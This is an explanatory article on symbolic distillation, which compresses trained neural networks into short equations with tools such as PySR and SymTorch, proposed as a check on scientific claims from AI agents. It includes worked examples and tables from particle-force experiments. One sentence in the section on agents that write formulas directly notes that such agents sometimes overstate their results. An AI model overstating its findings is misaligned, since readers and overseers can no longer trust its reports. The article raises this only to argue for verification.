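# Distilling Learned Models into Compact Equations as a Check on AI-Driven Scientific Claims

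## What is symbolic distillation, and what could it check?

Symbolic distillation replaces a trained neural network, or one part of it, with a short mathematical formula that gives nearly the same outputs. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) set out a general version of the method and used it to recover known force laws from simulated particles. The method may also serve as a check on automated scientists, meaning AI systems that analyse data or run experiments and report scientific claims with little human direction. People can read a formula, work out what it implies for a case nobody has measured, and find that it is wrong, but they can do very little of this with a list of a million network parameters.

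Suppose an automated scientist analyzes a large set of measurements and reports a regularity in them. Its evidence is a neural network that was trained on part of the data and predicts the rest well. Astronomers are already in this position. For three centuries people have tried to predict when a system of several planets will become unstable, so that planets collide or fly off. The best predictors are now neural networks, which are more accurate than the formulas people derived, but people learn little physics from them. *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (Alford, Gu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a network on 113,543 simulated three-planet systems and distilled it into equations that approach the network's accuracy. The equations have faults, but the causes can be found. For example, the equations exaggerate the width of one band of unstable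 orbits, and the team traced this error to a single variable, which records how much the sizes of the planets' orbits fluctuate.

### Why a proof checker is not enough

Mathematicians can check a machine's result with a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof. Nobody then has to trust the person or machine that wrote the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-produced mathematical results, many of them with Lean proofs.

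*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) tried to apply this machinery to empirical questions, and its examples show the limits. In one, someone draws ten balls from a box of 50, and all ten are black. Lean can verify a calculation of the chance that the next ball is black, but only after someone has assumed how the contents of such boxes vary and that the drawn balls are not put back. Across four problems of this kind, the human reader had to approve only about 30 lines of assumptions and conclusions, for proofs of about 300 lines. But a scientific theory generalises from observations, and no number of observations can prove it. Lean can certify that a prediction follows from a model, but a human still has to judge whether the model describes the world.

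People argue over empirical claims from AI systems as they do over other scientific claims. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that AI agents at its biology laboratory had discovered an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses, and by early October people were arguing about it, according to the headline of Hunt (2026), *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. In physics, *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes a general move from building guarantees into an algorithm to testing the model after training. A distilled equation could be one such test.

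Some doubt that science needs to look inside the network at all. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) borrows the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how a scientist arrives at an idea and how the scientist justifies it. Ideas have come from dreams and accidents, and on this view the inner workings of an AI model matter no more than the dream did. Malone, in *AI’s black box problem*, quotes the theoretical physicist David Sutherland, who ranks reproducibility above interpretability. This seems right if the claim is only that a network predicts well, since fresh data can test that without a formula. A claim to have found a law goes further. Ptolemy's astronomers predicted the positions of the planets impressively for a thousand years by stacking circles on circles, and an essay in The Transmitter attributes Newton's advance to compression, because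 one law covered orbits, falling apples and tides. A formula makes the claim to have found a law definite enough to refute.

### From weights to a formula

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Its inputs are numbers, such as the masses and positions of some particles. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on to the output. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are close to those in known examples.

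Nothing in that procedure requires the weights to resemble a law. What the network has learned is spread across thousands or billions of weights, and usually no single weight corresponds to a mass or a distance. The weights are also not unique, because swapping two units in a layer along with their connections changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. Cranmer and colleagues also point out that many networks consist of straight-line pieces. Such a network can follow a curve closely within the range of its training data but continues in a straight line beyond it.

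Ordinary regression adjusts the constants in a form that a person has chosen, such as a straight line. Symbolic regression searches for the form and the constants together. The program combines variables, constants and operators such as addition or the exponential into candidate formulas and looks for those that best fit the inputs and outputs (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025, *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*). The idea predates modern AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces it from John Koza's 1992 work on evolving formulas to Schmidt and Lipson, who in 2009 recovered conservation relations from recordings of moving objects.

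A search that minimised only error would tend towards ever longer formulas, so the programs also track complexity, the length of a formula. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) uses a program called PySR, which writes each formula as a tree and counts the nodes. The formula k/r² has five: the division, k, the power, r and 2. PySR returns the Pareto front, a list of formulas that no other formula beats on both complexity and error. Someone then has to choose from the list, and a physicist does not always want the most accurate formula. Tan and colleagues give the example of Newton's F = ma, which deliberately leaves out drag and relativity.

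Symbolic distillation applies this search to a trained network. The researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the outputs of the whole network or one part of it, and searches for a formula, called the distilled equation, that reproduces those outputs.

### Where a formula comes from

Two identical formulas on paper can rest on quite different evidence, depending on what their makers fitted them to.

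A formula fitted to raw data is tested directly against the measurements, including their noise, but the search for it can be very large. For example, a particle's acceleration might depend on a sum of contributions from a hundred others, so that the full law consists of one function inside the sum and another outside it. If each function has a billion candidate formulas, a direct search has to cover every pair, 10¹⁸ in all. If a network has already learned the two functions in separate parts, each can be searched for separately, which reduces the total to two billion candidates. In the particle simulations of Tan and colleagues, symbolic regression on the raw data failed to find the forces, but distillation of the network found them.

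Unlike measurements, a network's outputs add no new measurement noise when a formula is fitted to them, and the researcher can generate as many as the search needs, at any input. But the formula is then also meant to reproduce every mistake the network makes.

An AI agent can also write a formula down directly, using a mix of derivation, guesswork and numerical trials. In *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations*, Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga (2026) gave agents a program that computes exactly how strongly a set of water waves interact at chosen frequencies, and asked for the general formula. Different polynomials apply in different frequency regions, much as |x − y| equals x − y on one side of a boundary and y − x on the other. Fifteen of 18 runs found a correct formula for at least one region, and four found the formula that holds in all of them. Conventional symbolic regression failed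 on this problem. When an agent writes the formula directly, there may be no network to compare it with, so a reader has to ask which cases the agent tested, and agents sometimes overstate their results. Zhou and colleagues note that even a long run of successful tests cannot prove that a formula works everywhere.

### Four claims in one equation

A reader who accepts a distilled equation as a discovery tends to accept four claims at once:

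1. The equation matches the network.
2. The network matches the data.
3. No other equation would do as well.
4. The equation describes the mechanism.

Fidelity is how closely the distilled equation matches the network it came from. Accuracy is how closely an equation or a network matches the data or the real system. Identifiability means that only one equation in the class searched is compatible with the available observations. Mechanism has no comparable score, and the natural test is to change something in the system and see whether the outcome changes as the equation predicts.

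*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of how people verify the output of AI scientists, makes a similar distinction. A good fit to data that the search never used is evidence that an equation predicts well, but it does not verify the further claim that the equation is the true physical law. The survey describes a recurring failure in the literature, where an interpretation gains credibility from the best-supported part of the result it accompanies.

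An invented example shows how some of the claims can be true while others are false. A laboratory measures the force between small, electrically charged beads. The beads repel each other with a force of q₁q₂/r², where q₁ and q₂ are the charges, r is the distance between the beads, and the units make every constant equal to 1. The staff don't know this law. At first all the beads have a charge of 1, so the true force is 1/r², and the staff train a network to predict the force from r.

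**The equation matches a network that does not fit the data.** Suppose training goes badly and the network computes something very close to 1/r. Distillation returns 1/r, which agrees with the network to within a tenth of a percent at every distance tried. But at distance 2 the measured force is 0.25, while the network and the equation both give 0.5. Fidelity is almost perfect but accuracy is poor, and only checking against the data will reveal the problem.

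An equation can also be more accurate than the network it was distilled from. On one grid of simulated planetary systems, Alford and colleagues' equations predicted the time to instability with a typical error of 1.52 powers of ten, compared with 1.74 for their neural network. An equation with perfect fidelity would have repeated the network's larger error. Low fidelity therefore indicates that an equation describes the network poorly, but is little evidence by itself of how well the equation describes planets.

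**The network matches the data, but another equation would fit equally well.** Now suppose training succeeds on twenty measurements at distances between 1 and 1.2, each with an error of about 2 percent. Distillation returns 1/r². It could just as easily have returned 6.23·e^(−1.83r), because the two formulas never differ by more than 1 percent over that range. They are also almost equally complex, with five and six nodes. But at distance 3, the inverse-square formula gives a force more than four times as large as the exponential does. The network can't be used to choose between them. If it extrapolates in a straight line past 1.2, its predicted force reaches zero near distance 1.8 and then becomes an attraction. Fidelity, too, is specific to a range of inputs, and an equation that closely matches the network within the range of the data may not resemble it at all outside that range.

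Removing the exponential from the permitted operators would eliminate that rival without any new observations, so the definition of identifiability has to include the class of equations searched. Fidelity can also depend on the permitted functions. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) studies networks whose connections each carry a learned curve. It defines symbolic fidelity as the share of active connections that a short formula from a declared list of functions can match within a set tolerance, so changing the list can change the score for the same network.

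The same ambiguity arises in real searches. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) ran PySR 25 times on data about colliding atomic nuclei. Where equations of similar accuracy and complexity described noticeably different surfaces, it chose the one closest to a neural network's surface, because the networks were generally more accurate and varied less from run to run. This is a sensible way to make the choice reproducible, but it adds no observation that could distinguish the equations. Benchmarks with known answers show that an equation can score highly and still have the wrong structure. In *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data* (2026), a method found equations for 31 known laws. All had an R² above 0.99 on test data, where 1 is a perfect score, but only 19 had the structure of the true law. In the other 12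 cases, the true law might have scored even higher, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) accordingly reports exact recovery separately from predictive accuracy.

The obvious remedy in the laboratory is to measure at distance 3. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation discovery, recommends testing outside the original range like this, but cautions that the new data may still be too weak to tell the candidates apart.

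**An equation can fit better than any other in its class and still have the wrong mechanism.** Suppose the laboratory now measures precisely from distance 1 to distance 10, with beads of many sizes. It records their masses but not their charges, and each bead's charge in this batch equals its mass. Among formulas in mass and distance, only m₁m₂/r² matches the network, which in turn matches the data. But the force depends on charge, not mass. If someone drains the charge from one bead, the force disappears, while the equation predicts no change. More measurements on the same batch would never have exposed the error. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) describes uniqueness as ensuring that a model captures the true mechanism, but that holds only if the class contains the true mechanism.

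Dust grains suspended in a plasma, an electrically charged gas, are close to a real version of these beads. *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023) trained a model on experimental data and extracted each grain's mass and charge along with the forces. In standard theory, the charge grows as the cube root of the mass, but the grains departed from that rule. A formula that used mass in place of charge could have absorbed the discrepancy into its exponents and still predicted the forces well.

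## How is a trained network turned into an equation?

Current tools descend from a procedure developed by Cranmer and colleagues. The researcher first builds a network from parts that people can examine one at a time, then trains it with a penalty that limits the number of signals between the parts, and records each part's inputs and outputs. A search program then looks for formulas that reproduce the recorded outputs from the inputs. The researcher chooses one formula for each part, replaces the part with it, and refits the constants. Success depends largely on how the network is built and trained.

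### Choosing the parts

For their simulated particles, Cranmer and colleagues used a graph neural network, which treats a system as a set of objects joined in pairs. One small network, the message function, takes the properties of two particles, such as their masses and positions, and computes a list of numbers called the message. The program adds up the messages each particle receives. A second small network, the node function, takes this sum and the particle's own properties and outputs the particle's acceleration. Newton's mechanics has the same structure, in which you calculate the force between each pair of particles, add up the forces on each particle and divide by its mass. Training only compares the predicted accelerations with the simulated ones, so it doesn't require the messages to be forces.

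The network's layout is itself a hypothesis that interactions in the system occur in pairs and add up. A force between two particles that depended on the position of a third would not fit naturally into this layout. Assumptions like these, which shape what a network learns beyond its training data, are called inductive bias. Too little inductive bias also causes problems. Tan and colleagues warn that a network with a looser layout may split one function across several components, so that no single component yields a physically meaningful formula.

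### Keeping the signals few

A message in these networks had room for 100 numbers, while a force in a plane has two components. With so much room, the message function can encode the force in countless ways, most of which would not give a short formula. Cranmer and colleagues therefore added a charge for message size to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = error in the accelerations + 0.01 × average size of the messages + a tiny penalty on the weights

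The size of a message here is the sum of the absolute values of its components, known as the L1 norm. A component stays active only if it reduces the prediction error by more than it increases the penalty. In a network for simulated dark matter, one of the 100 components kept a standard deviation of about 0.01, while the other 99 fell below 10⁻⁸. The team also tried a bottleneck, which limits the message to two or three components but requires knowing the right number in advance. Another variant treated each component as a noisy signal and penalized the information it carried.

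There is a reason to expect forces in particular once the messages are short. Leave the masses aside, and suppose the network predicts the net force on a particle perfectly, however many neighbours the particle has. With one neighbour, the node function φ must turn that neighbour's message e₁ into the force f₁. With two neighbours, it receives e₁ + e₂ and must return f₁ + f₂. So

φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

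A continuous function with this property is linear, so it can only stretch, rotate or mix the components of the message. If the message has as many components as the force, and φ loses no information, the function can be inverted, and each component of the message is a linear mixture of the components of the true force. With 100 components it can't be inverted, because many different messages produce the same force. Consistent with this, the true forces explained at least 94 percent of the variation in the main message components under the bottleneck, but less than 4 percent without any limit on the messages. No real network predicts perfectly, so the argument gives a reason to look for forces in the messages but does not guarantee that they are there.

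### Recording what each part does

After training a network on each particle simulation, Cranmer and colleagues took the message component that varied most and collected 5,000 examples of it, along with the input masses, charges and positions. They then replaced the two particles' positions with the displacements Δx and Δy and the distance r. This makes the search much easier, since formulas can use r directly instead of computing it as the square root of a sum of squares. It also builds knowledge of the physics into the search. For an unfamiliar system, researchers have to guess which combinations of variables matter, and a bad guess can make a simple law look complicated.

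In some experiments, Tan and colleagues trained networks on only ten data points, with a penalty for violating a known differential equation. They then used each network to generate 5,000 new points for the search.

Keeping a separate record for each part allows the search to cover two billion single formulas instead of 10¹⁸ candidate pairs. It also reduces the number of variables in each search. In an example from Cranmer and colleagues, each data point is a series of 100 time steps with five numbers per step, and the outcome is the square of a sum with one term per step. A search on the raw data has 500 input variables. With separate records, the search for the inner function, which computes each term, has five, and the search for the outer function, which squares the sum, has one.

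### How PySR searches

Even a single function has an enormous number of candidate formulas. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis, 2023) counts up to 15³⁵, or about 10⁴¹, ways to string together 35 symbols from an alphabet of 15. Requiring the physical units to balance eliminates many of them. In one small example, where the target is a velocity and formulas have at most five symbols, this requirement cuts 268 expressions to six. For longer formulas, too many remain to try them all.

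Cranmer and colleagues did most of their searches with Eureqa, a commercial program. Cranmer developed PySR, an open-source program. Both imitate natural selection. PySR keeps 31 populations of 27 formulas each by default, according to its *API Reference*. Each formula is represented as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables and constants at the tips. In each population, PySR repeatedly draws formulas at random, 15 at a time by default, and nearly always selects the fittest. Fitness combines low error with low complexity. PySR then copies the selected formula and changes the copy.

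Most changes are mutations, which alter one spot in the tree. A mutation can turn k/r² into k·r² by replacing an operator, into k/m² by replacing a variable, or into k/r² + m by adding a branch. Occasionally the program instead performs a crossover, which swaps branches between two formulas. For example, swapping the k in k/r² with the m₁m₂ in m₁m₂ + r produces m₁m₂/r² and k + r. The program then keeps or rejects the new formula with a probability that depends on its fitness.

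Mutation alone would handle constants badly. A formula with the right shape but the wrong constant can have a larger error than one with the wrong shape, and selection would discard it. PySR therefore periodically runs a standard numerical optimiser on the constants. It also simplifies formulas, such as x + x + x to 3x, which leaves room for other terms under the complexity limit. Good formulas migrate between populations, and the program penalises formulas whose complexity has become common so that the search does not concentrate on one length. It keeps the best formula found so far at each complexity and takes the Pareto front from this collection.

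A demonstration in PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data* shows the kind of list that results. The data are 100 points from the formula 2.5382·cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5, with three irrelevant variables mixed in. The list starts with a constant at complexity 1 and includes x₀² at 3, x₀² + cos(x₃) at 6, and x₀² + 2.457·cos(x₃) at 8. At complexity 10 it has (cos(x₃) − 0.197)·2.5382 + x₀², which is the true formula rearranged.

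That example has no noise and a short answer. On harder problems, randomness matters more because two runs can return different lists of formulas. PySR repeats a run exactly only if the user fixes the random seed and turns off parallel computation. However long it runs, an evolutionary search can't establish that no better formula exists, so failing to find a simpler one is weaker evidence than it seems.

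### Picking one formula from the list

Cranmer and colleagues chose from the front with a rule that rewards a large fall in error for a small increase in complexity. Each formula gets a score by comparison with the next simpler one on the list:

score = −ln(error ÷ previous error) ÷ (complexity − previous complexity)

Because the rule uses logarithms, a fall in error from 0.5 to 0.05 counts as much as a fall from 0.05 to 0.005. For example, four formulas might have complexities 3, 5, 7 and 9 and errors 0.50, 0.48, 0.05 and 0.049. The step from 3 to 5 barely reduces the error and scores ln(0.50/0.48)/2, or about 0.02. The step from 5 to 7 cuts the error almost tenfold and scores ln(0.48/0.05)/2, or about 1.13. The last step scores about 0.01. The rule selects the formula with complexity 7, because adding more complexity barely reduces the error.

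Real lists can be less clear-cut. Cranmer and colleagues published the list for a two-dimensional simulation with an inverse-square force, where the message should be a mixture of m₂Δx/r³ and m₂Δy/r³. The power of r is 3 because Δx and Δy grow with distance. The table shows the more accurate half of the list, with scores calculated from the published errors.

| Complexity | Formula for the message | Error | Score |
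|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −184Δy/r² | 914 | 0.25 |
| 12 | −142m₂Δy/r³ | 160 | 0.44 |
| 14 | (2.78 − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 131 | 0.10 |
| 16 | (31.6Δx − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 69 | 0.32 |
| 18 | (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 42 | 0.25 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.4 | 0.42 |
| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.0 | 0.01 |

The formula at complexity 12 has the highest score by a narrow margin. It has the correct dependence on mass and distance but omits Δx, and its error is almost nine times that of the formula at complexity 20. PySR's default rule avoids choosing it by first discarding every formula whose error exceeds 1.5 times the lowest on the list, then taking the highest score among the rest. Here that leaves complexities 20 and 22, and the rule picks 20, which has both displacements in the right form plus a small stray constant. Users can also select by score alone or by lowest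 error.

The "best" equation depends partly on the scoring rule, which is a convention, and on how the program measures complexity. Cranmer and colleagues counted an exponential or a logarithm as three times as complex as an addition, and a different weighting could change which equation is chosen. They justified the scoring rule because it did best at recovering known equations in their tests. That is a reasonable basis for a default setting, but an auditor would still want to see the whole list of candidate equations.

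### Putting the equation back

The chosen formula replaces the part of the network it came from. In the particle networks, one formula replaces the message function and another replaces the node function, and together they give a single equation for the acceleration. Combining them also removes an ambiguity. If the messages are twice the true forces, the node function has to halve them, and the two factors cancel in the combined equation.

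The message and node functions can also divide the calculation in other ways. In gravity, the force on a particle is proportional to its own mass m₁, but its acceleration is not, because m₁ cancels. When Tan and colleagues repeated the particle experiments, m₁ was missing from the message formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² forces. The message function could compute accelerations directly, with the node function only passing on their sum, and the predictions would be just as good. Someone who read the message formula alone as a force law would get the role of mass wrong.

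The last step is to refit the constants. The network only approximates the data, and the equation only approximates the network, so the errors accumulate. Cranmer and colleagues therefore kept the equation's form and refit its constants to the original data. This can make the equation more accurate but less faithful to the network, because only its form still comes from the network. To learn what the network computes, it is better to use the constants from before the refit.

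### What SymTorch adds

Cranmer and colleagues wrote their code for particular graph networks. SymTorch, a package Tan and colleagues released in 2026, applies the procedure to any part of a network written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The user wraps the part and runs data through the network. SymTorch then records the part's inputs and outputs, passes them to PySR and returns a front for each output. The search took about ten minutes on a laptop processor for the particle networks.

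The wrapped part can be any function that turns numbers into numbers, not just a neural network. Tan and colleagues wrapped a small language model that answered arithmetic questions. For addition, the front contained x₀ + x₁, but the selection rule picked a longer formula with small extra terms. This isn't necessarily a failure of the rule, because the target was the model's answers, including its mistakes, rather than the correct sums.

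SymTorch can also shorten messages by pruning them during training. It repeatedly finds the message components that vary least over a sample of data and switches them off, until only a few remain. Tan and colleagues present this as an improvement on the bottleneck because the user doesn't need to know the system's dimension beforehand. But they also say that pruning stops when the number of components matches the system's dimension, which was two in every case. For a system of unknown dimension, the user would still need some way to decide when to stop.

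Wide layers need a different treatment because the search slows down sharply as the number of inputs grows. One layer of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 inputs. Tan and colleagues compressed these to the 32 combinations that varied most, compressed the outputs to eight, and searched for eight formulas in 32 variables. Such formulas can run in place of the layer, but a reader learns little from them because their variables are statistical mixtures with no obvious meaning.

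Once a formula is in place, the rest of the network can keep training. The formula is differentiable, so the training procedure can calculate how a small change in an earlier layer would affect the final error. Tan and colleagues tried this on a network that compressed ten measurements into three coordinates and predicted how those coordinates would change. They replaced the predicting part with three equations, then held the equations fixed and retrained the compression for 200 passes through the data, which recovered some of the accuracy lost in the replacement. An auditor should note any such retraining, since the surrounding layers may have learned to compensate for errors in the equation.

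When part of a network is too complicated for a short formula to describe everywhere, SymTorch can fit a formula that describes its behaviour only near a chosen input. It takes the data points nearest to that input, adds random points around it and gives the closer random points more weight.

### Other routes to a formula

Distillation adds the formula after training. Other methods bring formulas in earlier, or use the network only as a tool along the way.

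SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, needs no neural network at all. The researcher writes a library of terms that might appear in the equation, such as x, xy and x², and assumes that each variable changes at a rate equal to a weighted sum of those terms. Linear regression finds the weights, and the method forces as many of them as possible to zero. The Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, shows why this is attractive:

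dx/dt = σ(y − x),  dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − βz

A library with a constant, the three variables and all products of two variables has ten terms. The regression therefore has to find 30 weights, of which only seven should differ from zero, and a computer can do this almost instantly. However, the equation can contain only terms that are in the library. To find e^(−1.83r), the library would need that exponential with the 1.83 already included, whereas PySR can build the exponential and fit the number. A later version of SINDy trains a network alongside the regression to find coordinates in which few terms are needed. This version finds the equation during training, but is still limited to the terms in the library.

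AI Feynman uses a network to find out how to break a problem up. Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Feynman*, start from a table of data and look for properties that would simplify the search. For example, a function might depend on x₁ and x₂ only through their difference. To test this, one shifts both variables by the same amount and sees whether the output changes, but the table almost never contains the shifted point. A network trained on the table can estimate the output there. A similar test shows whether a function is a product of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂. If it is, then for any constants c₁ and c₂,

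f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) · f(c₁, x₂) ÷ f(c₁, c₂)

For Newton's law of gravitation, the program started with nine variables: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. Matching the physical units reduced these to six. The program then used the network to find two symmetries of the kind just described, which left four variables, and to show that the function was a product of two factors. It solved each factor by fitting a polynomial. The program found all 100 equations in a test set from Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier public software found 71.

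AI Feynman uses its network only to help find an equation, but the network's errors still affect the result. The program accepts a function as a product if the discrepancy stays below ten times the network's own error, so a less accurate network makes the test less strict. When the program splits a product, it also has to generate the table for the first factor from the network, so searching that table for an equation is effectively distillation. The method also needed 100,000 data points for each network.

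Once trained, an equation-learner network is already a formula. Kim, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, replaced the usual nonlinear functions in the units with mathematical operations, such as sine, squaring or multiplication. The number of layers limits how deeply these operations can nest. A penalty on the weights drives most of them to zero during training, and the user reads the formula off the connections that remain. The equation differs from the network only by the tiny weights that the user drops, so there is hardly any gap in fidelity to measure. The network can also be trained together with ordinary layers. In one test, the ordinary layers turned images of handwritten digits into numbers, and the equation-learner had to learn to add them.

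Training is the hard step with an equation-learner. Ordinary networks usually reach similar accuracy from different random starting weights, but an equation-learner can get stuck on the wrong formula. Kim and colleagues therefore ran 20 trials for each function and counted how often the right formula appeared. To choose among the resulting formulas, they proposed testing each one on a range twice as wide as the training range, where the correct formula usually had a far smaller error than the others. This test requires data from the wider range.

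Kolmogorov-Arnold networks fall between an ordinary network and an equation-learner. Each connection applies an adjustable curve in one variable, and the units mostly add up their inputs. The curves are usually splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly, so they can take almost any shape. After training, the user compares each curve with a list of familiar functions, allowing for shifts and stretches, and substitutes the best match. The user can plot each curve and judge the match by eye, which isn't possible for a message function with seven inputs.

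In practice the substitution often fails. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* describes a network that learned sin(x)/x accurately, although none of its curves resembled a sine, a reciprocal or any other short formula. Training had rewarded only the accuracy of the final output, and many combinations of odd curves produce the same output. Converting the curves one at a time adds to the problem because it doesn't account for how an error in one affects the rest of the network.

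The proposed remedy is to include the formulas in training. Each connection gets a set of candidate functions alongside its spline, with a gate on each option, and training penalizes every open gate. If a familiar function fits, the other gates tend to close. If none of the candidates fits, the spline stays, and the user can see that this part of the network has no short formula built from those functions. On sin(x)/x, this method produced a network in which every active curve matched a short formula. Even then, the complete equation can be hard to read, because composing a few layers of simple curves can produce a very long expression.

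## When has distillation recovered a law that was already known?

The easiest way to judge distillation is to test it on a system whose law is already known. Researchers can simulate the system, train a network only on the resulting motion, and check whether the distilled equation matches the law used in the simulation.

### Forces between simulated particles

Cranmer and colleagues simulated groups of four or eight particles in two and three dimensions, under six force laws. Masses attracted each other with a force of m₁m₂/r or m₁m₂/r², charges interacted with a force of q₁q₂/r², and springs pulled or pushed every pair of particles towards a distance of 1. The other two laws were a spring force with friction and a force that switches off when two particles are closer than 2.

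For each system, they trained four versions of the graph network to predict accelerations. One had no limit on its messages, and the other three used the bottleneck, the L1 penalty and the penalty on information, respectively. They called the last version KL, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of information.

The team then compared the most active message components with the true forces and published the results for four of the six laws. The numbers in the table are R² values for the best linear fit, where 1 means the forces explain all the variation in the messages. A tick means symbolic regression on the messages also recovered the force law, and a cross means it did not.

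| Law | No limit | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 ✗ | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 ✗ | 0.185 ✗ |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 ✗ | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 ✗ | 0.425 ✗ |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 ✗ | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 ✗ |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 ✗ | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 ✗ |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
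| Springs, 3D | 0.036 ✗ | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |

Distillation recovered the law from the bottleneck network in all eight cases, from the L1 network in six and from the KL network in four. It never recovered the law from the network with no limit.

The L1 failures on charges are worrying because they did not show in the network's predictions. In three dimensions the L1 network had the lowest prediction error of the four, 0.94 against 0.99 for the bottleneck, yet its messages had almost no linear relation to the forces. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), a forerunner of this work, assumed that a network that accurately predicts unseen data has learned some general physical knowledge. That may be true, but the knowledge need not be in the messages, which are the part searched for equations. It is unclear why the L1 penalty worked for masses and springs but not for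 charges.

The KL results are harder to interpret. For springs in three dimensions, the search succeeded even though the R² is only 0.214. This may be because the search used only the most active message component, while the R² covers all three. The choice of search program may matter too. The ticks and crosses come from PySR, but Cranmer and colleagues generated the paper's example formulas with Eureqa. Their list of failures includes a formula for this same case, 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which leaves out the distance r.

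### Reading a recovered formula

A correct formula can look quite different from the textbook law. In these simulations a spring pulls with a strength of 2(r − 1), which becomes a push when r is less than 1. The x-component of the force is this strength times Δx/r, or 2Δx(1 − 1/r), and the y-component has the same form. The message should be a mixture of the two, possibly with a constant added. For the L1 network in two dimensions, the expected and recovered formulas were:

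expected: (a₁Δx + a₂Δy)(1 − 1/r) + b

recovered: 0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

Multiplying out the brackets in the expected formula gives a₁Δx + a₂Δy − (a₁Δx + a₂Δy)/r + b, so the two agree if a₁ is 0.60 and a₂ is about 1.36. The search fitted the coefficient of Δy twice and got slightly different values. The mixing weights have no physical meaning, because the node function can undo the mixing. The constant is harmless too. Every particle in a simulation has the same number of neighbours, so the constants add up to a fixed total that the node function can subtract. (Cranmer and colleagues print the expected formula with r − 1 where this derivation has 1 − 1/r. That looks like a slip, since their recovered formula has 1 − 1/r.)

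Some failures also look respectable at first sight. For the 1/r force in three dimensions, the network with no limit on its messages produced this formula:

(0.041 + m₂ × [0.021 if Δz > 0, otherwise 0.067])/r

The equation is short and contains the neighbour's mass and a division by distance. But it makes the message jump when the neighbour crosses from one side of the particle to the other, and it omits Δx and Δy.

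### Energies instead of forces

Physicists can also calculate motion from energy. In Hamiltonian mechanics, a formula gives a system's total energy in terms of positions and momenta, and the rate at which that energy changes with each of them determines how the system moves. Cranmer and colleagues built a second kind of network on this principle. It computes an energy for each particle and each pair, adds them up, and derives the motion from the total. Energy is a single number, so the message has the right number of components by design.

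For charged particles, the energy of a pair should be proportional to q₁q₂/r. Distillation returned

0.0019q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂

The last three terms don't change when the particles move, so they don't affect the motion, even though they look like errors. Training could not have removed them by comparing accelerations. Because of such terms, the team also couldn't check this network with a linear fit, as they had for forces, and had to rely on the formula.

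The energy network therefore yielded the charge law, which the L1 network had not. Cranmer and colleagues report that they could extract potential energies for all their systems, and that they recovered the same kinetic energy formula for individual particles each time. However, the design assumes that the total energy is a sum over particles and pairs.

### A repetition six years later

In 2026, Tan and colleagues repeated the force experiments with four particles in two dimensions. They used four of the laws and added networks whose messages they pruned during training. They searched both message components for each law, making eight searches per type of network. The bottleneck and pruned networks gave the correct form in all eight searches, the L1 network in six, and the KL network and the network with no limit in four each.

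The grading was fairly generous. Tan and colleagues counted a formula as correct even if it contained only one of the two displacements, or if a small constant had crept into a term. One component of the pruned network for charges, for example, gave

q₁q₂(Δx − 0.033)/((r + 0.036)r²) + 0.086

This is recognisably an inverse-square law, but it has two stray constants inside the main term and no Δy.

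The bottleneck succeeded again in the repetition, but some other results changed. The network with no limit yielded nothing in 2020 but half the components in 2026. The KL network yielded the 1/r law but not the 1/r² law in 2020, and the reverse in 2026. Differences in training or grading may explain these changes. Whatever the cause, a single failure or success with one of these less constrained networks is weak evidence about the method.

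Prediction error was again a poor indicator of whether distillation would recover the law. For springs, the KL network's error was about 45 times that of the bottleneck network, but both gave the right form. For charges, the network with no limit predicted slightly better than the bottleneck network but gave no law.

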